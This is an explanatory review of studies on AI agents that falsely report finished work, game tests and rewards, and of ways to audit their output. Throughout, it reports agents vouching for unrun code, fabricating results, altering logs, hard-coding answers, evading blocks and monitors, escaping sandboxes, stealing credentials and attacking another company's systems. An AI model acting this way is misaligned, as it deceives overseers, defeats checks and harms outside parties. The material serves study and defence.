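In four of the nine reports, models vouched for code that had never been run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program had produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An evaluator scored Qwen3.6's web-research agent 5 out of 100 on both practice cases and found no matching citations. One round later, Qwen3.6 called the agent complete and validated.

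Even a report that the records didn't contradict could be a poor guide to how well the work performed. Agents that the coding agents built from scratch averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on held-out cases. Wang and colleagues didn't count a failure on those cases as a contradiction, because the coding agent hadn't seen them.

The finished agents also made false reports. In 13 of 33 runs where a coding agent extended an existing agent, the extended agent claimed outcomes that its own logs or files contradicted. One left four of its five required output categories empty on every held-out case and still said it had finished. A user who has an agent built this way may therefore get a false report from the coding agent, then more from the finished agent every time it runs.

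### When a robot stops too early

Agents that have to judge the outcome for themselves also err more often towards claiming success. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs that moved a simulated robot's arms. They could see camera images and sensor readings, while a hidden program decided whether each task had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra claimed success on 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so on 13 of 38 failed attempts with one harness and 11 of 41 with another. Across these three set-ups, the models wrongly reported failure on only two of 126 successful attempts.

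An agent can report unfinished work as complete without being dishonest. Suppose a robot keeps trying a task until a check accepts the result, and the check wrongly accepts one failure in ten. If the first seven tries would all fail, there is a 52% chance that the check accepts one of them and the robot reports a false success. If the check wrongly rejects a success, the robot tries again, so these mistakes seldom reach the final report. Selecting by an imperfect score produces exaggerated results in the same way.

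Lyu and colleagues call these false claims overclaims, but making one is different from skipping a file and claiming to have read it. The robot's controller had to interpret what it saw, and its own record may not have contradicted its conclusion. Many attempts also hit a time or usage limit before the agent could report anything, so part of the difference between models comes from how often each one got to report.

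### Research write-ups

Research results are harder to check than a list of opened files, and a convincing write-up may be all that most readers see. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to write their own papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

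The agents repeatedly reviewed their own drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of trying something else.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes two AI agents that chose which verdicts on their work to mention. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, but a more lenient outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited that tool in their final reports. The verdict was real, but anyone who read only that verdict would have been misled about the paper's chances. One agent also declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, and neither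 had spent half of its $3,000 budget.

The caveats didn't make the papers much more honest. One reviewer said the writing was so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agents had done and found. A reader needs to know which limitation undermines the main result, and a long list of minor ones can hide it. Yang and colleagues suggest testing any measure of honest reporting on three versions of the same report, one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. If a measure only penalises false claims, an agent can score well by claiming almost nothing.

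With only two papers, the study can't show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Either could have affected their scores, but neither explains why the agents ignored their own negative reviews.

### Reward, confusion or deceit

Training is a plausible cause of false reports. If a grader sees only the final message, an agent that admits skipping 30 files will probably score lower than one that claims to have read them all. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

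Either that remedy was too narrow or the graders weren't the only cause. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the problem could arise even if the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are easy enough for a model to finish every time, it never has to learn the difference between doing the work and reporting it done. The difference appears only later, on longer or duller tasks. None of these studies changed how a model was trained and then measured its reports, so both explanations remain guesses.

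Some false reports look like confusion. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 delivered the third version of an agent, but its final report described features that it had added in the fourth and then discarded. GPT-5.5 had apparently lost track of which version it was delivering.

Agents can also be confused about what they have just read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof, in some of its reports the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, without noting the change. It seems to have recognised a familiar argument and filled in the version it expected. In the same reports, it stated that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step lacked one.

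Confusion is a less convincing explanation for most of the OverclaimBench results. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent might easily overlook two files out of 100, but it is hard to see how it could overlook 90. A better guess is that agents tend to end a review by calling it complete, however much of the material they have read.

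Showing an intent to mislead would require evidence that the agent knew its claim was false. OverclaimBench and *AgentSWE* show that the agent usually had the information it needed to report correctly, but not that it noticed this information and decided to hide it. Qwen3.6's claim that its web-research agent was validated comes closest to showing intent, because the bad scores were in the feedback it had just received, but Qwen3.6 could have written the same report if it had ignored that feedback.

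Admissions are weak evidence too. All 339 claims in Yang and colleagues' study come from cases in which an agent conceded the point after a challenge. The researchers checked the claims against the records, so the agents weren't conceding just to be polite. But an agent's later account of why it made a mistake may be no more reliable than its original report. The agent that invented the user's 16 answers later admitted making up the decisions. In its written reasoning at the time, however, it had stated after each empty reply that the user had picked a particular option. Nothing in that reasoning shows that it knew it was fabricating the answers.

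Transluce looked at such reasoning where it was available, but its severe category isn't limited to lying. A false claim can be severe because of its consequences alone, and an invented result counts as flagrant even if nothing shows what the agent believed. The 1.8% therefore includes some cases without any evidence of intent.

Agents sometimes knowingly break rules about checking their work. In one of Transluce's sessions, an agent reasoned that it should follow the workflow the user had explicitly asked for, but then decided the fix was too small to need all those steps and went ahead without them. This was a skipped process rather than a false report.

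The strongest evidence of an attempt to deceive comes from a 2026 security incident at OpenAI, in which agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR's investigation found that the agents had experimented with altering their logs because they expected the scorer to read them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear signs of faked tool use, which an agent forgetting which files it had opened would not explain.

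## How training and selection strengthen or weaken metric gaming

A model may fake a test result in one attempt out of a hundred. Whether it later does so more often depends largely on how those attempts score. In reinforcement learning, an evaluator scores a model's many attempts at a task, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The program receives only the scores, so it reinforces an attempt that took a shortcut as much as an honest one with the same score.

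### How a rare shortcut takes over

Suppose a model solves 30% of its tasks when it works honestly. In 1% of its attempts, it uses a shortcut that solves nothing but passes the tests 90% of the time. After each round, the developers keep the attempts that passed and train the next version to imitate them. The odds of a shortcut (the ratio of shortcut attempts to honest ones) then change as follows:

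new odds = old odds × (shortcut's pass rate ÷ honest pass rate)

Here the odds triple every round, because 90 ÷ 30 is 3.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.6% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 45.0% | 57.0% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 88.0% | 82.8% | 3.6% |

The first two rounds look like ordinary, modest progress. By the sixth, the pass rate has nearly tripled and the model solves almost nothing.

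The result depends heavily on the two pass rates. If the tasks were easier and honest work passed 80% of the time, the shortcut would account for only 2% of attempts after six rounds. If better tests let through only one shortcut in ten, the shortcut's odds would fall by two-thirds every round. Real training methods are more complicated, and many also make low-scoring attempts less likely. They strengthen shortcuts for the same reason, but only shortcuts that the model sometimes tries.

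Selection can strengthen metric gaming without changing the model, because later versions of an agent inherit shortcuts saved in its harness, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a habit spread from one reward to several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% and use of "gremlin" rose 52%. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that many of the creatures appeared in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

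OpenAI then compared answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets. The designers wanted playful writing, and mentioning a goblin had become an easy way to score as playful.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins rose in those samples, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Playful answers receive a high reward, some of them contain goblins, and the model starts writing about goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation, and this strengthens the habit.

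GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures such as goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the overused words. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding product, Codex.

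There is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 picked up the habit from its training data. OpenAI doesn't report training a second model on the same data with the goblins removed, which would show how much of the habit came from that data. Mentioning goblins also wasn't a way of avoiding work, but an unfounded claim that "all tests pass" could spread by the same route, and fewer people would notice it.

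### Claims that earn credit

Training can also lead a model to make more empty claims about its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained models to answer science questions, and a judge scored the answers against a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. One model first learned to imitate answers that a teacher model had written to satisfy the rubric. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly described its answers as correct, well structured or long enough without providing the required content.

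After 600 steps of training, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers. The researchers had the same judge re-mark the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for claims alone, and the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The stricter instructions may also have removed some deserved credit, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Another model started with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's guidance on answers the model wrote itself. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and re-marking lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The first model had probably picked up the teacher's phrases before reinforcement learning, which then strengthened them.

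### Blocking the shortcut during training

Developers can keep training from reinforcing a shortcut by making sure it earns no reward. Alibaba's Qwen team tried this while training a coding agent on bugs from real projects. Later versions of the projects already contained the official fixes, so an agent could look them up on GitHub, which hosts the code. The team removed the most obvious links to later versions, but agents learned during training to reconnect to GitHub or download the projects' histories, according to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026).

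The team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. Cutting off the internet entirely wasn't practical because agents need it to install software. The team plotted SWE-bench scores during training with and without the block. Without it, the agent got better at retrieving fixes as it became more capable, so its score reflected both skill and copying. When the commands were blocked, the agent's average number of turns per task grew from 50 to 130, which the team interpreted as a new ability to work on long problems.

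The team inspected the agent's work by hand and concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking. But the inspectors could find only tricks they recognised, and a keyword-based rule can miss others. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an experiment with another model, Qwen3-32B. Its developers counted commands such as "git log --all", which lists a project's full history, so they measured attempts to find the fix, whether or not they worked.

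Penalising suspicious behaviour is riskier than blocking it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses OpenAI's 2025 experiments with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the model could learn to hide its intentions and keep hacking, because an attempt that cheated without mentioning it kept the full score.

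### A lineage that hacked less

Selecting agents by their scores doesn't always increase hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent spent eight days rewriting the harness of another agent that did AI research tasks. The second agent's model stayed the same. The system kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score, and accepted seven of 99 proposals.

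They then had the agents speed up kernels, a type of task that hadn't been used in the selection. They counted a case as reward hacking if the gain didn't persist when a whole AI model trained with the kernel, as in the kernel study appended to *SpecBench*. The second column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Hacked, out of 38 cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 21 | 55% |
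| After 47 proposals | 15 | 39% |
| Final agent, after 85 proposals | 12 | 32% |
| Agent designed by people | 15 | 39% |

Much of the apparent conflict with the goblin case arises because this experiment selected solutions using a score from held-out data, which the agent couldn't see while it worked. Fitting a solution too closely to the visible score would often have lowered this hidden score, so the shortcut had a low pass rate in the earlier formula. The result is encouraging for hidden scores, but it gives no reason to trust scores that a system calculates for itself.

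It also doesn't identify which rewrites reduced the hacking. The final agent had an instruction reminding it that a hidden test would score its work, and a guard that rejected nearly empty code. Either could have helped, as could its new search method or much shorter prompts. A third safeguard, a penalty meant to avoid lucky high scores, can't have made a difference because it didn't change the candidates' ranking. The agent may have become better at writing kernels whose gains carry over, which would lower the measured hacking rate even if it was just as prone to cheating.

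The final agent and the human-designed one differ by only three cases, and the rates come from a single lineage. One rewrite also changed the scoring of a held-out task. The scoring script had been failing every test case whenever one failed, and the rewrite corrected this. Srikanth and colleagues present the change as a repair, which seems fair, but it means the agent's code could affect the agent's hidden score.

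### Whether stronger models game more

Every frontier model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested across eight settings gamed its instructions to some extent, and Grok 4 had some of the highest rates. Rogero lists conflicting results on whether more capable models do this more often. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, except among the Claude models. A report by Cursor also found more cheating by more capable models, except among the GPT models. SpecBench found less cheating by more capable models. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

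The formula suggests that the results conflict because a stronger model is better at finding shortcuts but needs them less, since it can do more tasks honestly. On ImpossibleBench, honest work never passes, so only the skill at finding shortcuts matters. On ordinary tasks, the reduced need for shortcuts may matter more, at least until the tasks become too hard. This explanation fits the results, though none of these benchmarks tested it directly.

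The best evidence on difficulty comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on tasks such as searching service logs, cleaning data and speeding up code. The tasks could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. In one, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a folder of grading data that wasn't mentioned in the instructions and copied the answers from it in two steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model, but it submitted an empty file and made-up accuracy figures.

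Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks but the same shortcuts. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. These are five of the results:

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Shortcut rate, standard tasks | Shortcut rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
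| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the hard tasks. Their ability to complete tasks was only weakly correlated with how often they took shortcuts (about 0.26). Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, for example, completed almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 often took shortcuts.

Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and initial training, but V3 then learned mainly by imitation and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The rest of their later training also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to hacking. The newer Claude models took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, and Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their training.

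The small rates in this benchmark need some caution. Each model attempted ten instances of each six-step family of tasks, plus 35 chains of tasks, which makes about 70 observations per family. One shortcut would give a rate of about 1.4%, yet the paper reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 in every family, so these can't be simple counts from the runs it describes. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero, but it means that the order of the models near zero tells us little.

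METR's own results also suggest that task difficulty affects how often models hack. In a report covering February and March 2026, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. A model that shows little hacking on one set of tasks may therefore attempt it most of the time on another.

### Asking a model not to cheat

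In 2025, METR tested whether instructions would help. It gave a model the same task with different additions to the prompt and counted how often the model hacked. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to the methods the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
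| A request to take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Asking the model not to cheat made no difference, and the prompt that described most explicitly what the designer wanted had the highest rate of cheating. These differences may be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of five, which would be consistent with 20 attempts per prompt. In that case, 70% and 80% would be 14 and 16 attempts.

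Instructions worked better than this for GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench's short problems. But they often fail, possibly because models don't always recognise a shortcut as cheating. In Thaman's experiments, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their shortcuts, often as efficient or practical. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because some models have mentioned in their reasoning an instruction not to cheat and then broken it.

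### Habit or calculation

If past rewards have only left a model with a habit, it should take the same shortcut whether or not anyone is likely to check. If the model considers how likely a check is, changing its beliefs about that should change its behavior.

In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart program draw in under 150 milliseconds without changing the picture, and mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. The automatic test for speed and correctness was temporarily switched off. In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by spoiling the picture, noted in its reasoning that no test would catch this, and marked the work as ready.

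The researchers took one of these runs and had the model continue it many times from just before that decision. When they added a message that the test was back on, the cheating disappeared. A similar message that the test was still off had little effect, so a reminder about testing can't by itself explain the change.

In another experiment, the model had to add an automatic check of every file in a project that already contained 258 errors. In 69 of 100 runs it left the errors in place, usually by writing a check that looked only at newly changed files. Telling the model that the check would be reviewed reduced the cheating, but less when the reviewer was a simple text-matching program than when it was a senior engineer. The model often guessed which command the program would search for and included it.

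The scoring rule mattered too. One of six tests wrongly required a function to report that 7 is not prime. The model hard-coded this wrong answer more often when failing any test meant a score of zero than when passing five tests earned five-sixths of the credit.

These results suggest that this model's gaming is more than a crude habit, but they don't show how much of it comes from such beliefs. Some of it looked less calculated. The model sometimes wrote "I want to pass" just before deciding to cheat. When the researchers replaced those sentences with other continuations, hard-coding fell by only about 5 percentage points, which could be chance. The model also wrote misleading summaries without any sign of planning them.

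Another difficulty is that switching a test back on also gives the model evidence that somebody cares about the result, so a model that optimizes only for its user's approval might respond the same way.

### When the grader and the user disagree

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid this problem by giving the grader different preferences from the user or developer. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each side prefers, not how AI models behave. If both copies follow the grader's preferences, a wish to please the user can't explain their behavior.

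The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader as training continued. This trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. In tests without a grader, the model's choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

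Another experiment gave the model a choice with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

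In both cases, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. The late model broke its promise nearly as often before seeing any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It seems to have already behaved as if finishing was what counted, and the documents about honesty changed that.

The same method gave a similar result for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After researchers trained it to cheat on tests, the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Training on particular cheats seems to have given this model a broader tendency to act as graders prefer, although Højmark and colleagues note that a model could instead learn only a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests.

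These figures don't apply to the public version of o3, which was trained further. The invented documents may also have been more convincing about some authorities than others, although the researchers tried to keep them balanced.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in coding tasks also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Ordinary training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case.

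Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, its hacking rate reached nearly 100%. The researchers then measured misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1, in situations where the model could, for example, blackmail somebody or frame a colleague. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without inoculation. With an inoculation prompt stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

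A possible explanation is that models associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other. Giving models permission to cheat would weaken that link. However, another attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result (Golechha et al., 2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance with about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. When questioned afterwards, the model approved of hacking, even under pressure to change its answer. But once it had learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without inoculation. The model's statements about hacking were therefore a poor predictor of how later training would affect it.

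Inoculation doesn't stop the hacking itself. A model that learns to cheat with permission still gets inflated scores, so developers need better tests even if the cheating no longer spreads to other behaviour.

Anthropic later tried the experiment on a much larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments that they knew to be hackable, and deliberately left out Anthropic's usual precautions against hacking. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks, so the training is a plausible cause.

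The model behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader and no reward for misconduct. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself, which differs from the 2025 results. It seems to have learned to do almost anything for a high score on its current task. Ordinary safety tests mostly missed this because they gave it no score to pursue.

OpenAI may have run into the same problem by accident. According to Rogero, its models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and then to gain administrator access. OpenAI found out in early July 2026, when the system crashed. It removed the models' access and fixed the weaknesses but continued training the same models. Within days the models found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face. The timing fits the idea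 that training strengthened the behaviour, but nobody has reported retraining the models from a point before the first break-in to see whether they would do it again.

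## Checking whether the artefacts are worth having

Training and selection strengthen whatever the evaluator rewards, so the owner of a library of 400 tools needs better evidence of the library's value than the number of tools in it. The owner can run the tools on hidden tests, see whether later work uses them, remove them and see what changes, compare the agent's reports with its logs, inspect a random sample, or wait for results outside the system. Some of these checks take much more effort than others, and a system can learn to game any of them.

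### Hidden tests and judges that read code

Held-out tests expose a tool that works only on examples its maker could see. Somebody has to write these tests and keep them secret, and a few may not be enough. A program that gives wrong answers for 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten held-out tests chosen at random.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with two other ways of catching reward hacking. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agents could edit the tests and the script that ran them, but the researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten. The second method flagged any change to the test files. In the third, a model read the problem and the finished program, but not the tests, and classified the program as an honest attempt, a hack, or a heuristic that works for many inputs but not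 all. People reviewed the flagged submissions. The counts below come from the published percentages and error counts, and the judge's row covers only two of the agents.

| Method | Submissions | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 462 | 7 of 14 | 4 |
| Edits to test files | 462 | 1 of 14 | 5 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 308 | 9 of 11 | 3 |

The held-out tests' false alarms were legitimate programs that ran too slowly or mishandled an unusual case. The tests also flagged three heuristics, but three others passed every test. Edit detection can't catch hard-coded answers, which made up all but one of the hacks. Its false alarms came from an agent that deleted the tests after passing them.

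Gabor and colleagues conclude that model judges are highly effective in clear-cut cases. On the 145 problems whose tests matched their descriptions, GPT-5 caught every identified hack and raised one false alarm. But the two agents produced only four of these hacks, and a judge that catches 70% of hacks would catch all four about a quarter of the time. The figures also exclude any hacks that every method missed.

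The weak performance of held-out tests seems to conflict with SpecBench, where they exposed gaps of up to 100 points. One reason is that Gabor and colleagues drew their held-out tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so a program that passes one set will usually pass the other. Zhao and colleagues wrote hidden tests that combine features, and their programs were much longer. The two benchmarks also measure different things. Judges are useful for finding out whether an agent cheated, but they should clear an honestly written database even if its features don't work together. Difficult hidden tests are useful for checking whether the software works.

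A system can game hidden tests by reading them or by stopping them from running. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, therefore treats that code as hostile. Its graders run the code under an account that can't read the expected answers or write to the score file, and they give a score of zero if fewer tests run than expected. The developers also attacked their own graders to find weaknesses.

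Another defence is to include a test that no agent can pass honestly. Wahi discovered this by accident in a suite of 47 contract reviews, where one faulty case required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation. Agents that had found stored answers scored 47 out of 47, compared with 68.1% in an environment without those files. Such a case takes almost no effort to add, but it won't catch an agent that copies only some of the answers and skips the faulty case.

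Hidden test sets also need to be large enough. On Wahi's largest suite, a round of optimisation raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. He considers this good evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

### Use by later work

Counting how often later work uses a tool is very easy, because the harness can log each call. The counts reveal duplicates and tools for problems that never come up again, as they did with LEGO-Prover's lemmas.

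*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used this signal to remove skills from a library. Agents attempted each machine-learning task 50 or 100 times, recording lessons as skills and choosing which ones to read before the next attempt. Deleting any skill that an agent had ignored for five attempts in a row improved results by 4.1% on average, compared with keeping them all. Merging similar skills improved results by 2.2%.

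One of the models, gpt-6-sol, chose only 0.5 to 0.6 skills per attempt, so under this rule it could keep about three older skills at a time. Its results still improved slightly, which suggests it lost little of value.

They also tried turning successful skills into permanent rules. A skill qualified if the agent had selected it for at least one record-setting attempt. This test has the same flaw that H59 exploited in Eurisko, since a skill that the agent always selects gets credit for a record whether or not it helped.

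An agent that earns credit when its tools are used can call them unnecessarily, or split one tool into five that call each other. Counting use can also undervalue a tool for restoring lost data, which may go unused for a year and then save the project. Heavy use doesn't prove that a tool helps, as the SkillFlow results showed.

### Taking the library away

A removal test measures the library's benefit directly. The owner runs the system on new tasks with and without the library, giving both versions the same total budget. That budget has to cover building and searching the library.

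TroVE's advantage nearly disappeared in such a test. Sesterhenn and colleagues also checked whether a poor method of choosing among answers had hidden the library's value. They counted a question as solved if any of 15 attempts was right. By this measure, TroVE solved 44% of the questions and the plain model solved 43%.

Li and colleagues tested Claude Code with and without skills it had written itself. The runs with skills scored lower despite using a higher effort setting, so the difference in effort is less of a concern than if they had scored higher.

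*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that an agent's average score was 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with human-written skills and 85.2% with its own. But the comparison includes only tasks that the agent's skills covered, so it shows that self-written skills can help where they apply. An owner also pays for skills that don't help with the next task.

The value of a library also depends on which agent uses it. *LH-Bench* (2026) removed expert instructions for turning visual designs into web pages. Without them, quality on a five-point scale was 0.87 points lower for Codex, but only 0.15 lower for Claude Code and 0.05 lower for Gemini CLI. With just seven pairs of runs, the smaller differences could easily be chance.

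A removal test needs many tasks to detect a modest benefit. If a system solves about half its tasks, the test needs about 1,570 separate tasks per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 100 per version for a 20-point difference. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers. Removing tools one at a time can also miss a benefit, because removing one of two duplicates changes nothing even if the system needs one of them.

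Some developers build removal tests into training. *SkillMaster* (2026) describes an agent that earns a reward when its edit to a skill helps on a few sample tasks. Performance fell when the developers removed this reward, and also when they chose the sample tasks at random instead of from the same family as the original task. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a reward for later improvement was essential, and that performance dropped clearly when the agent could no longer merge or delete material.

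An agent given a reward like this may write skills that suit only the sample tasks. It could also move its basic functions into the library, so that it fails when the library is removed. Comparing the system with the original agent, which never had a library, avoids the second problem.

### Comparing reports with logs

Comparing an agent's work report with its log catches overclaims. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and check each one against the agent's earlier actions. Its instructions draw on the types of false claim the researchers had already found. They compared it with a baseline that gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

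The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports, which the researchers had labelled by hand. The counts in this table are calculated from their percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector catches 87% of unfaithful claims. The 93.06% is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught.

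In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector, unlike the baseline, caught this. It also wrongly flagged a file that a standard installation command normally creates, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed.

These results come from public projects, and the researchers acknowledge that their labels may contain the same errors as the detector's output. FaithDetector also can't detect whether the work was worth doing. For example, an agent that accurately reports making 400 stubs has made no false claim for it to find.

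Reading every log takes a lot of work, so NIST has several models review its test logs and combines their scores. The models became more reliable reviewers when NIST told them the intended solution. NIST warns that checking only a few logs by hand may miss rare cheating.

Choosing what to check can save a lot of money. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compared two ways of using a model to check a coding agent. Checking whole attempts cost 3.5 times as much as no checking and raised the success rate only from 75.5% to 75.9%. Checking just 3.4% of the agent's steps added 9% to the cost and raised the success rate to 77.2%, though that gain of 1.7 points is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

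An agent can defeat this check by altering its log or by hedging every claim. The log therefore belongs in the protected part of the system. Yang and colleagues warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector may teach it to write false claims that the detector misses.

### A random audit of 400 tools

Suppose the owner of the 400 tools picks 40 at random and tries each one for half an hour. This takes 20 hours instead of 200. If four are useful, the best estimate is that 10% of the library is useful, or 40 tools. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval:

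(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the useful share of the sample (0.1), n is the sample size (40) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 4% to 23%, or 16 to 92 of the 400 tools. That is too imprecise to compare two similar libraries, but more than precise enough to reject a claim that all 400 tools are useful.

Audits are much worse at finding rare faults. If four of the 400 tools leak passwords, a sample of 40 will miss all four about 66% of the time.

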